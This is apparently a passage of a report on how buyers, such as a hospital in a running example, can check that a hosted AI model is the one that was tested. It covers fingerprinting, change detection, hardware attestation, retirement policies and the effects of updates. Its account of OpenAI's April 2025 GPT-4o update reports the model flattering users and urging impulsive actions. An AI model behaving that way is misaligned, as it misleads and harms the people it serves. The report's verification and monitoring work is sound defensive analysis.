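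He then audited 96 endpoints of 13 open models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts. The whole audit cost $7.20. On 92 endpoints the answers pointed to the advertised model. Of the other four:

- One host served Gemma 4, a Google model, under the name of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. It called itself Gemma 4 when asked, and its bills counted tokens the way Gemma 4 does.
- One gave the answers that the advertised model gives with its reasoning mode switched off.
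- Two remain unexplained, and one of them is the service of the company that developed the model.

Outright swaps therefore seem rare on OpenRouter. But a second test, which compared each endpoint with other hosts of the same model, flagged 22 of the 96 as different, including 18 that Parikh had identified as the advertised model. For example, one DeepSeek model reasoned before almost every answer on 11 of its 15 hosts, never on three, and 38% of the time on one. An endpoint can be closer to the advertised model than to any of 93 others and still behave differently from the copy someone assessed. Ristea and Mavroudis make the same distinction. Tests that tell one model from another average out small variations, so they may miss drift within a single named model.

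Parikh also found a check that any customer can make with an invoice. Hosts charge for the text that goes into the model, which can include prompts they add. A one-line question was billed as 12 input tokens on GPT-4o and 1,247 on Grok 4.7, so something adds more than 1,200 tokens to every message. The vendor in the hospital example could send the same short message each day and watch the count. A jump would suggest a new hidden prompt, but a steady count wouldn't rule one out, because five models in the study knew the current date although their bills showed no added text.

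Compression remains hard to detect from outside. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tried to detect hosts that store weights in 4 bits instead of 16. It succeeded with every type of question for a model of 4 billion weights, but with only some types for smaller models.

When a closed model reaches buyers through a reseller, the developer's own service can act as the reference. *KBF* (2026) compares the reseller's endpoint with that service by probing the limits of what the model knows. Across 16 commercial endpoints, it detected all 155 model swaps that would have saved a reseller money, and it raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of an endpoint with itself. If the hospital's vendor buys through a reseller, it can run this kind of check today, even if it recorded nothing in March.

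### Watching one endpoint for changes

The hospital mainly needs to know whether one endpoint has changed since a given date. This is a narrower question than which model the endpoint serves, and some methods can answer it with few resources.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to each endpoint every hour and requested one token in reply, along with log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each candidate token. These values vary between requests but have a steady average, so a lasting shift in the average indicates a change. The method can detect a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

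They followed 189 endpoints from 10 providers, most of them for several months in 2025, and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models. That is 0.86 per endpoint per year, so a buyer who relies on an assessment for a year should expect roughly one change. They found no changes in OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which included one of the pinned versions in the later fingerprint study. The two studies cover different months, but together they make it more plausible that an endpoint can have many fingerprints while its behaviour stays steady. They also deliberately set a high detection threshold, so they could have missed small changes.

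Only 23% of the endpoints on OpenRouter returned log probabilities, so *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the model's answers. It searches for very short prompts where the model's top two choices for the first word are about equally likely. At temperature zero the model should always give the same word, but on these prompts it sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights usually breaks the tie, after which only one word appears.

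Suppose two words are equally likely and the tester collects 50 answers at the start. If the model later changes and always gives the same word, the test misses the change only if all 50 early answers were that word, which has a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. An unchanged model causes a false alarm if all n later answers are the same word. The probability of this is 2 × 2⁻ⁿ, which is 25% for three answers and 0.2% for ten. In practice, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues spread the questions over five prompts and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.

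The researchers found usable prompts on 78% of 131 endpoints. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public notice confirmed one of these changes, in which the hosting company Together AI had redirected the name of one Mistral model to a larger one. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year.

For a few dollars, the vendor could have monitored the provider's model starting in March and continuing after the hospital's go-live. An alarm would show that something had changed, but not what, or whether it affected summaries. Monitoring that starts in June can't detect a change made in April.

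All the tests in this and the previous three subsections rely on observing a system's behaviour from outside. Their evidence grows with the number of questions, but they can't prove that the model in service is the one assessed if the provider is set on deceiving the tester.

### Measurements signed by the hardware

Proof of identity has to come from the machine that runs the model. Recent processors and graphics chips can create a protected environment, a closed-off part of the computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the machine's operator can't read or alter it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe how an outsider can check what runs there. Applied to the hosted edition, the process would go as follows:

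1. The chip computes a digest of the software that starts in the environment. People in this field call the digest a measurement.
2. The environment creates a fresh pair of encryption keys and keeps the secret one inside.
3. The chip signs a report that contains the measurement and the public key. It uses a signing key that nobody can extract from the hardware, and the chip maker vouches for that key.
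4. The environment loads the model and computes the digests of the weights, which go into a signed report as well.
5. The hospital's software checks the signature, and compares every digest with the one that the laboratory recorded in March.
6. If they match, the hospital's software encrypts each note so that only this environment can read it.

The last step matters because a genuine report from one machine would be useless if the notes went to another. The provider reveals only a digest of its weights. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that the report serves as a content digest for a hosted model, so a name that leads to a matching report is stable by construction. Any change to what the chip measures, disclosed or not, produces a different report.

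The match covers only what the environment measures. If the provider's filters run on a separate, unprotected server, they can change without affecting the report. The hospital should also ask for separate digests of the weights, the system prompt, the filters and the serving software. With one combined digest, a routine security patch would look the same as a new model. The hospital can also learn little from a digest of software that nobody outside the provider has examined. Schnabl and colleagues therefore want providers to publish the software and its build instructions, so that others can rebuild it and get the same digest.

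The hospital also has to trust the company that made the chip. Researchers have broken protected environments before, and a report from a type of chip with a known flaw deserves less trust. Ristea and Mavroudis add that the method assumes the provider sets up the environment correctly, and that it fails if the provider controls the whole attestation system.

### How the result reaches the buyer

Few hospitals could interpret a chip's raw measurements, so a specialist verifier usually does it. RFC 9334, the internet engineering community's description of remote attestation, describes two models for this. In the passport model, the provider's machine sends its measurements to the verifier, gets back a signed result and shows it to each customer. In the background-check model, the machine sends its measurements to the customer, who passes them to the verifier and waits for the answer.

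The purchasing consortium from the hospital's example could be the verifier in either case. With passports, it would check each of the provider's machines periodically, and the hospital would check only the consortium's signature and the date. Passports need to expire soon after they are issued, because the provider may restart a machine with other software after the check. With background checks, the hospital gets a fresh answer for each new connection, but the assistant stops working if the consortium's service goes down.

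### Audits inside a protected environment

A matching digest is useful only if the assessment recorded the right one. Schnabl and colleagues avoid this problem by running the assessment in a protected environment. The provider uploads its encrypted model and the auditor uploads its encrypted test, so neither sees the other's secrets. The environment runs the test and signs a statement that combines the result with the digests of the model and the test, and the statement goes into a public log. When a user later connects, another protected environment loads the model and stops if its digest differs from the one in the log. With each answer, the user can get a signed record that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

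If the laboratory had worked this way, its 3 in 500 result would have included the digest of the model it tested, and nobody would have needed to save answers for a later comparison. This would also have prevented accidental mix-ups, such as a provider testing one version and releasing another. The design proves that a particular test gave a particular score, but not that the test was good.

The prototype ran a small Llama model, compressed to 4 bits, on ordinary processors because the protected environments it used had no access to graphics chips. Running it cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without protection and $0.12 on a graphics chip. It generated fewer than two tokens per second, which is far too slow for a hospital ward.

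### What protection costs now

Graphics chips with built-in protection have greatly reduced the slowdown this causes. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, ran two models on a single chip with protection switched on and off. Without protection, the chip produced 17.7% more text per second with the smaller model and 21.1% more with the larger. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a newer generation of chips and found a performance loss of only 1–3% in a well-configured system. With standard software settings the loss was 30–40%, mostly because protection slightly delays every instruction the main processor sends to the graphics chip, and standard software sends many.

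Asad and Grunseid work for a company in this business, but they compared the two modes on the same machine and identified the settings responsible. Configuration probably explains part of the gap between the two studies, though the chips and models also differ. Neither study covers the overhead of producing and checking the signed reports, or the engineering work of moving a large service onto protected machines. Still, a provider can no longer refuse on the ground that protection makes models too slow to be practical.

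### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics rather than trust in the chip maker. The provider publishes a digest of its weights in advance. With each answer, it supplies a proof that the weights matching the digest produced that output from the given input. Anyone can check the proof, which reveals nothing else about the weights.

The obstacle is the time it takes to generate the proofs. Gao and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which one prediction by a small image-recognition model took 41 minutes to prove. By 2024 a system called zkLLM could handle a language model with 13 billion weights, but Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues note that each proof still took several minutes. If the hospital's doctors request 1,000 summaries a day and each proof takes five minutes, the proofs will take about 83 hours of computing a day and need at least four machines.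 The provider's model is probably also much larger than 13 billion weights. Faster methods may have appeared since, but Ristea and Mavroudis still described the field in 2026 as a subject of active research.

A proof about the weights, like a digest of them, does not cover the system prompt or filters. Unless the provider also commits to those, it can change them and every proof will remain valid.

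### What each method needs from the provider

| Method | What the provider has to do | What the buyer needs | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers with a saved sample | Nothing beyond answering | Repeated answers saved at the time of the assessment | The two sets of answers are hard to tell apart |
| Comparing answers with open weights | Nothing beyond answering | The weights and a machine that can run them | The host's answers fit the published model |
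| Tracking log probabilities | Return them with each answer | A record that starts at the assessment | No lasting shift since the record began |
| Tracking prompts with tied answers | Accept temperature zero and show the first word | The same | The same |
| Hardware attestation | Run everything relevant in protected environments and publish what the measurements mean | The assessed digests, and trust in the chip maker | The machine loaded the assessed configuration |
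| Audit in a protected environment | The same, and let the auditor's test run there | Trust in the chip maker and a look at the test | This configuration got this score |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Commit to a digest and generate a proof for each answer | Software to check the proofs | These weights produced this answer |

The first four methods work without the provider's help, but a provider can block some of them without meaning to. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked the one-token requests that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues relied on. The last three methods need the provider to take part. Audits and high-stakes decisions justify asking the provider to do so, according to Ristea and Mavroudis, while outside monitoring suits anyone who mainly wants to notice drift.

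The hospital in the example uses an ordinary provider that offers no hardware attestation, so it can only monitor the model and ask the provider about changes. When Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues contacted providers in mid-2025 about suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. A monitoring alarm in July would give the hospital a reason to question its March evidence, but the hospital might never learn what had changed unless the provider had already agreed to tell it.

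## Agreeing on versions, notice and withdrawal

The hospital can't make the provider explain a change, because its contract is with the vendor. Whatever it wants to know about the hosted model, it has to require from the vendor, which then has to get it from the provider. Before the hospital relies on the March test, it needs to settle five points:

- which version of each part of the served configuration the evidence covers;
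- who may change each part;
- how long before a change the hospital will hear about it;
- what new evidence will come with the change;
- how the hospital will learn that a claimant has withdrawn an attestation.

The vendor writes the system prompt, so it can promise not to change the prompt without asking. For the model, it can usually offer only the terms that the provider publishes for all its customers.

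### What the providers promise

Providers deliberately point some model names to different models over time. Google switched the name gemini-flash-latest to a new model in January 2026 and to another in May. A pinned version should stay the same until the provider retires it, although the fingerprint results above leave some doubt about whether providers keep to that exactly. The main providers' policies differ most in how much notice they give and in what happens to requests after retirement.

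| Service | Notice before retirement | Requests after retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own platforms | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Fail |
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants and image models, and possibly as little as 2 weeks for previews | Fail, though some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity |
| Google's Gemini API | No fixed period for stable models; recent cases range from none to 29 days | Often go to a newer model |
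| Google Cloud (May 2026) | A date follows once the next stable version is out; new users lose access a month before it | Typically fail |

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* also lists the earliest date on which the company expects it might retire each active model, about a year after release. Anthropic calls these dates tentative but has so far retired no model before its date. In May 2026, it listed 5 August for Claude Opus 4.1 and 29 September for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It retired Opus 4.1 on its listed date and Sonnet 4.5 two months later. Anthropic's newer model names, such as claude-opus-5-5, contain no date, so a buyer should ask whether they are pinned to a fixed version.

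OpenAI's *Deprecations* allows faster retirement when safety or compliance concerns require it. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the full six months' notice, but in October 2026 it gave GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months, without stating a reason.

Google's Gemini API has changed fastest. Google released gemini-3.7-flash as a stable model on 13 August 2026. Eight weeks later, on 8 October, it began sending requests for that name to gemini-3.8-flash, with no earlier warning in its release notes. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements, lists more redirections since. On 2 November, six weeks after saying that its 2.5 models were not deprecated, Google announced that requests for gemini-2.5-pro would go to gemini-3.8-flash, a model from a different product line, from 1 December. Requests for gemini-4-argon will go to another model from 15 December, nine weeks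 after its release and with two weeks' notice.

A buyer that relies on a test result is better off when a request fails than when it reaches a different model. If the hosted edition stopped working, the hospital's staff would notice within minutes and write their own summaries. If the provider rerouted the name to another model, the assistant would keep producing summaries from a model that nobody had tested for leaving out allergies. A vendor whose provider reroutes names should therefore check the notices daily and be ready to switch off the assistant.

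The policy also depends on who runs the service, so the hospital needs the policy of the platform the vendor uses. Anthropic's retirement dates don't apply to Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon sets its own. DigitalOcean, which resells access to other companies' models, emails customers 14 days before a retirement. According to a question on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, one Google page listed no shutdown date for that model while another listed 20 October 2026.

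### How long the March result can last

Suppose the provider released the hosted model on 15 January (invented, like the rest of the example). The laboratory tested it in March, and the hospital starts using it on 1 June, four and a half months after its release. How much longer the model stays available depends on the provider.

| If the model lasts | It ends | Use after 1 June |
|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks, like gemini-3.7-flash | 12 March | None |
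| 1 year, Anthropic's usual minimum | 15 January | 7½ months |
| 16.45 months, the median in one count | End of May | 12 months |
| 40.3 months, the longest in that count | Late May, two years later | Almost 3 years |

*Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) covers only 22 models retired by three providers, but 17 of them lasted less than two years. At the median lifespan, a hospital with a five-year contract would have to change models three or four times, even if it always switched to a model released that day.

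The notice period matters as much as the lifespan. Suppose the vendor needs three weeks to adapt its prompt to a replacement, the laboratory then needs four weeks to repeat its test, and the hospital's safety committee needs two more to review the result, for a total of 63 days. Anthropic's minimum of 60 days' notice would be three days too short even if the vendor passed it on at once, and 29 days' notice would be less than half the time needed. Six months' notice would leave about 17 weeks to spare.

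The hospital should act before the notice arrives. It can ask the vendor to start testing a successor as soon as the provider releases one, and ask the laboratory to set its certificate to expire no later than the provider's earliest retirement date. This is easier with the local edition because no provider can retire a file on the hospital's own server.

### The case for silent updates, and for notice

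Providers have good reasons not to keep every version running. Each one occupies expensive chips even if few customers use it. Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones, and Google gave capacity as its reason for closing the 2.5 models to new users in September. OpenAI cites reliability and a simpler choice of models for developers.

Giving notice of smaller changes raises different problems. If a provider finds a way to trick its model into revealing other people's data, announcing the fix in advance would tell attackers about the flaw. A provider with thousands of customers also can't know which of them a new filter will affect. If it sent a notice for every software patch, most customers would stop reading the notices.

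The buyer answers that the provider can't tell which changes are harmless. Suppose the provider tightens its filter on descriptions of self-harm, a sensible safety measure for a public chatbot. The filter then makes a hospital's model leave a patient's overdose last year out of a summary of their notes. The provider would regard the change as a minor improvement, but it could be the most dangerous one of the year for the hospital.

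The buyer has the stronger case when a change is planned, because the provider already knows the date and could easily announce it. The provider has the stronger case when a fix is urgent, but secrecy is only necessary until the fix is in place. A fair agreement would let the provider make the fix first and then report, for example within two working days, which part it changed and when. The vendor could then rerun a short test for missing allergies the same week.

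The parties also need to agree on settings, so the vendor should tell the hospital about changes to the interface as well as changes to the model. Anthropic's newer models reject requests that set the temperature, and Google has deprecated the setting. A laboratory that ran its March test at temperature zero couldn't repeat it under the same conditions on a model that rejects the setting, and the vendor couldn't monitor that model with the tied-answer prompts described above.

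### Withdrawing a signed claim

Suppose the laboratory finds in July that its staff misread some of the March summaries and that the true result was 9 omissions in 500. It can publish a correction, but the original report will still pass verification, because checking a signature needs only the statement, the signature and the signer's public key, none of which has changed. If the laboratory also put the report in a public log, it can't delete the entry, because such logs are append-only.

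Revoking the laboratory's signing key would be the wrong response, because it would cast doubt on every other report signed with it. Revocation makes sense if somebody steals the key. Even then, dated log entries let buyers keep relying on statements signed before the theft.

Several remedies exist, and they differ most in what happens when the buyer doesn't hear the news.

| Remedy | How it works | If the buyer hears nothing |
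|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The statement includes a date after which buyers reject it | Reliance ends on that date |
| Short-lived attestation | The claimant signs a fresh one every few days, and stops if the claim fails | Reliance ends within days |
| Revocation list | The claimant publishes a signed list of withdrawn statements | Reliance continues |
| Superseding statement | The claimant signs a correction that identifies the old statement | Reliance continues |
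| VEX document | The producer states whether a known flaw affects its product | Reliance continues |

The first two remedies are safer because they require a current positive statement. An attacker or a broken network connection can keep a revocation list from reaching the hospital, and software that treats a missing list as an empty one will then accept revoked items. The in-toto specification similarly advises that a policy should refuse a file unless an attestation clears it, because a policy that refuses only when it finds a bad report will approve the file if someone removes the report.

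Expiry dates alone don't solve the problem. If the consortium's summary of 20 May had lasted 90 days, it would have expired on 18 August. The researcher didn't announce the backdoor in Larkspur 8B until September, so the consortium would have had no reason to refuse a renewal in August, and the new summary would have run until 16 November. With weekly renewals, the consortium could have stopped signing, and every member's copy would have expired within seven days.

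Weekly renewal has drawbacks. For the hospital group's 25 products it means 1,300 signatures a year, which only software can handle. That software may renew a claim nobody has rechecked, and the new date would then show only that the signing service was working. The psychiatric unit's server would need a renewed attestation delivered every week even if it were offline. To keep every assistant from stopping if the consortium's service failed over a weekend, the hospital could let an expired attestation block new installations immediately but only raise an alarm for products already in use.

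Whether a claim should expire depends on what it is about. The vendor's record that it built a file on 11 February from certain inputs describes a past event, so the vendor needs to withdraw it only if it was false. A claim that a model is safe for clinical use should expire, because it depends on what people know, and that can change.

A VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) document gives a product one of four statuses for a named flaw: not affected, affected, fixed or under investigation. After the Larkspur announcement, the vendor could publish "under investigation" for the local edition the same day and update the status when its tests finished. Under CISA's 2023 minimum requirements, a status of "affected" must include advice on what to do, and "not affected" must include a reason.

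VEX suits models less well than software. Its standard reasons for calling a product unaffected concern program code, for example that the product never runs the vulnerable part. A vendor that fine-tuned Larkspur and could no longer trigger the backdoor would have to explain that in its own words, which software can't evaluate. VEX also covers only security flaws, so the laboratory can't use it to correct its count of missing allergies. Instead, the laboratory should sign a superseding statement and send it to everyone who received the original. The hospital should ask now to be included.

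### When the model or its grader is gone

Retiring a model version stops anyone from checking its test results, though it doesn't make them false. Of the four pinned versions in the fingerprint study, OpenAI shut down one in October 2026 and will shut down the other three on 14 January 2027. After that, nobody can repeat the measurement through OpenAI's standard service.

Ku and Siddiqui point out that Article 18 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep certain documents for ten years, and Article 19 requires them to keep automatic logs for at least six months. Neither article requires providers to keep the model itself available. If a patient came to harm, investigators couldn't tell from the logs two years later whether the assistant would have caught the allergy had a nurse worded the note differently.

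A replacement model isn't reliable evidence of how the old one behaved either. Ku and Siddiqui reanalysed answers from open models to 50 approve-or-decline cases. When they compared Llama 3.3 70B with the replacement that its host, Groq, recommended, 19 of the 50 decisions changed, and approvals fell from 23 to 6. For a different older model, 32 decisions changed with the recommended replacement, but the older model had approved 49 of the 50 cases, so that figure is less informative. The models ran with different settings, which may explain part of the differences. Chance probably explains little, because a model asked the same question three times nearly always gave the same decision.

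Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models and hopes to make them available again, but a hospital can't rely on that for an investigation. OpenAI's dedicated capacity might help a large customer. Otherwise the evidence has to be on file before the retirement date. For the hosted edition, that evidence is the 500 notes, the summaries the model wrote, the vendor's prompt, the settings, the reasons for each mark, and the repeated answers to fixed prompts that allow later comparisons.

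The model that graded the test can also be withdrawn. Suppose the laboratory used a language model to find missing medicines and allergies, and its provider retires that grader in the autumn. The laboratory tests the hospital's new model with a new grader and finds 7 omissions in 500 summaries, compared with 3 in March. The new model may be worse, or the new grader may be stricter. To find out, the laboratory can have the new grader mark the saved March summaries. If it finds 6 omissions there, most of the difference came from the grader. This works even though the hospital's old model is gone, provided somebody kept its summaries.

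Providers can withdraw evaluation tools as well as models. OpenAI scheduled its hosted evaluation tools, including their built-in graders, to shut down on 30 November 2026, and suggested that customers move to a separate product. A laboratory that kept its tests only on OpenAI's platform would need to export them by then.

### What Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to write documentation for the companies that build on those models, keep it up to date and make it available. The documentation has to explain what the model can and can't do well enough for those companies to meet their own legal duties. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture, licence, input and output formats, and training data.

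In the hospital's case, the vendor could ask for this documentation because it integrates the model into a product, but the hospital couldn't because it only uses the finished product. The duty to keep the documentation current also doesn't require notice of changes, so a provider could change its model and update the documentation afterwards without warning anyone.

Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, agree to update a model's documentation for new versions and to keep the old documents for ten years after the model's release. They also agree to answer a builder's request for further necessary information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. The vendor could make such a request after a monitoring alarm in July, though trade secrets may limit the answer. Not every provider has agreed to these terms; xAI, for example, signed only the code's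 chapter on safety and security.

Article 53 also exempts the developers of many free, open models from the documentation duty, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. Larkspur's developer might therefore not have to give the vendor any documentation, although the vendor would at least have the model's files.

### Contract terms

Since the law doesn't guarantee notice, the hospital has to get it by contract. Lawyers at the US firm Foley & Lardner, in an article for manufacturers on Mondaq, advise buyers of AI systems to ask for:

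- notice of material changes before they reach the buyer's live systems;
- an updated bill of materials and provenance record whenever the vendor retrains the model, changes important datasets, or replaces a component;
- a promise that these records are accurate and complete in all important respects, with a right to audit if errors in them contribute to a failure;
- the same duties on the vendor's own suppliers, including the provider of the underlying model;
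- preservation of evidence for later investigations.

If a vendor can't disclose something, the article suggests third-party review or escrow, in which a neutral party holds the information.

The hospital and the vendor will argue over which changes are "material" unless the contract defines the word. The hospital could list changes that always count, such as a new model name, a new system prompt, a change of host or region, and any filter change that the vendor learns about. It could also count any change after which the rate of missing allergies or medicines rises above an agreed limit in a repeat of the laboratory's test.

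The hardest term to obtain is one that passes the duties on to suppliers. A small vendor can't persuade a large provider to rewrite its standard policy for one hospital. It can promise only what it controls: to forward the provider's notices within a working day, monitor the model from the date of the test, save the evidence, and switch off the assistant if the provider reroutes the model's name. The hospital should also ask for the right to leave without penalty if a forced change arrives before the laboratory can test the replacement. That right would give the vendor a financial reason to choose a provider that gives enough notice.

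## How updates change a model's behaviour

Once notices start to arrive, the hospital has to judge which changes could affect the laboratory's result. The size of a change is a poor guide. Some small, well-meant changes have undone properties that people had tested, while some changes to every weight in a model have barely affected its scores.

### Retraining by the provider

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and, over the next year, released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness under the same name, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The April 2025 update made the model sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

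The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that score the model's answers during training. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, and OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

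OpenAI ran its usual checks before the launch.

| Check | Result | Why it didn't stop the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Test sets for mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | None of them tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests | No reason to block the launch | They mostly covered harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the new model | People can like a sycophantic model |
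| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction |

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it had noticed a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A buyer who tested GPT-4o on the Wednesdays before and after the rollout would have found the same model both times and missed the two other configurations in between.

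OpenAI expected the update to have a fairly subtle effect, so it didn't announce it. This supports the buyer's case for notice of minor changes. OpenAI has since promised to announce subtle updates too, and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch.

The episode also shows that an update can damage one property of a model and leave another intact. GPT-4o's scores for mathematics and coding looked fine, so a company that used it only to write code may have been little affected. Likewise, the hospital's laboratory could test an updated model and get 3 in 500 again, even though the model had begun to present a doctor's guess as a diagnosis.

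### Faults in the servers

A model's answers can also get worse without any change to the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and sells it through its own service, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. The faults affected some of these chips and services more than others.

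| Fault | What happened | Who it reached | Start and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour; at most 0.18% on Bedrock and under 0.0004% on Google Cloud | 5 August to 4 September, with the last platform done by 18 September |
| Corrupted output | A wrong server setting made unlikely words likely, such as Thai in a reply to an English question | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, on Anthropic's own service only | 25 August to 2 September |
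| Compiler bug | Code that picks the next word sometimes lost the most likely one | Haiku 3.5 and possibly others, on Anthropic's own service only | 25 August to 4 September for Haiku 3.5, and to 12 September for Opus 3 |

A repair exposed the compiler bug. Anthropic's engineers had added a workaround for a similar problem in December 2024. The following August, they fixed what they thought was the root cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper bug. The misrouting grew after another ordinary change, a rebalancing of traffic between servers on 29 August.

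Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August. Its tests hadn't caught the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations.

A buyer's spot check would probably also have missed the early misrouting. Suppose the hospital's vendor had rerun 50 of the laboratory's test notes on Sonnet 4 in mid-August. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted at random, the chance that all 50 were routed correctly is 0.992⁵⁰, or about 67%. But the misrouting wasn't random. A user whose request had reached a wrong server would probably reach the same server with the next one, so one customer could get a run of bad answers while another got none.

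The weights stayed the same throughout, so neither a version name nor a digest of the weights would have revealed any of this. Status notices may not help much either. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a notice from 27 October, initially listed three affected services but gave no cause. A customer couldn't tell from it whether the answers had become worse or only slower.

### Prompts and settings around the model

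In spring 2026 Anthropic had a similar problem in Claude Code, its coding assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes. The models that customers reached directly were unaffected, so Anthropic was in the same position as the hospital's vendor, which builds a product around a model.

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before answering, from high to medium. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much less waiting. It reversed the change on 7 April.
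- On 26 March, it began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug made this happen at every later turn, so the assistant seemed forgetful. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several layers of testing, and Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, and one of them showed a 3% drop. It removed the line on 20 April.

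InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's own staff were using different builds of Claude Code from the public. It also reports that a user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 of her session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching first towards editing first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in her report, but the symptoms match closely. Laurenzo could do this analysis only because she had the files, which is a good reason for the hospital's vendor to keep dated logs.

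A limit like the 100-word one could also cause harm in the hospital. Suppose doctors complain that the summaries are too long, the vendor adds a similar limit to its prompt, and a patient with nine medicines gets a summary that lists six. A vendor would make this kind of change in an afternoon and not think it worth a notice. Notice alone wouldn't protect that patient, so the hospital should insist on repeating the laboratory's test before any change to the prompt.

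A monitor can also miss a change in settings if it sets them to fixed values itself. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three*, a software practitioner's commentary, describes a public tracker that asks Claude Opus 5.5 the same 78 hard questions every day through Claude Code. The tracker always requests the same reasoning effort, so it would not have detected the change of 4 March.

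### Fine-tuning by the vendor

In the local edition, the vendor deliberately changed the model by fine-tuning it on 18,000 sample notes. Most research on the side effects of fine-tuning measures whether a model still refuses harmful requests. This research is relevant to a hospital because a fall in refusals after medical training is evidence that training on one subject has altered behaviour on another.

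In 2023 Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary, widely used instruction datasets could unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) attributes this to forgetting, in which new training overwrites some of what the model learned earlier. Refusals are especially vulnerable because they depend mainly on the first few words of a reply. The vendor couldn't rule out the problem by screening its notes for harmful text, because harmless samples pass such a screen, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out.

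Studies of newer models still find the effect, some of them in medical models. *SafeTune* (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on 8,000 doctor-patient consultations. The share of harmful requests it refused fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, while its score on medical exam questions fell only from 52.5% to 50.6%. A buyer who checked only the medical score would have seen almost no change. One repair method brought refusals back to 72.0% and left the medical score at 50.0%.

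*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with a medically fine-tuned version on six measures, including how each handled irrelevant details, contradictions and the order of events. The medical version did worse on all six. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety in conversation, likewise found that fine-tuning lowered the safety score from 5.60 to 4.50 for an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for a 32-billion-weight one.

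The effect isn't universal. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared several families of medical models with their general-purpose originals. One family became consistently safer, three became less safe, and in another the result depended on the model's size. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) trained three small models on healthcare, legal or finance data, with several training methods and three random starting points each, for 216 runs in all. Two of the models already had safety training. After ordinary fine-tuning, the share of harmful requests they answered rose by only 3.3 percentage points on average. The largest rise was 10.3 points, for Google's Gemma 2 after healthcare training. That model also lost accuracy on a test of common misconceptions after healthcare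 and finance training, while a Llama model gained slightly after legal and finance training.

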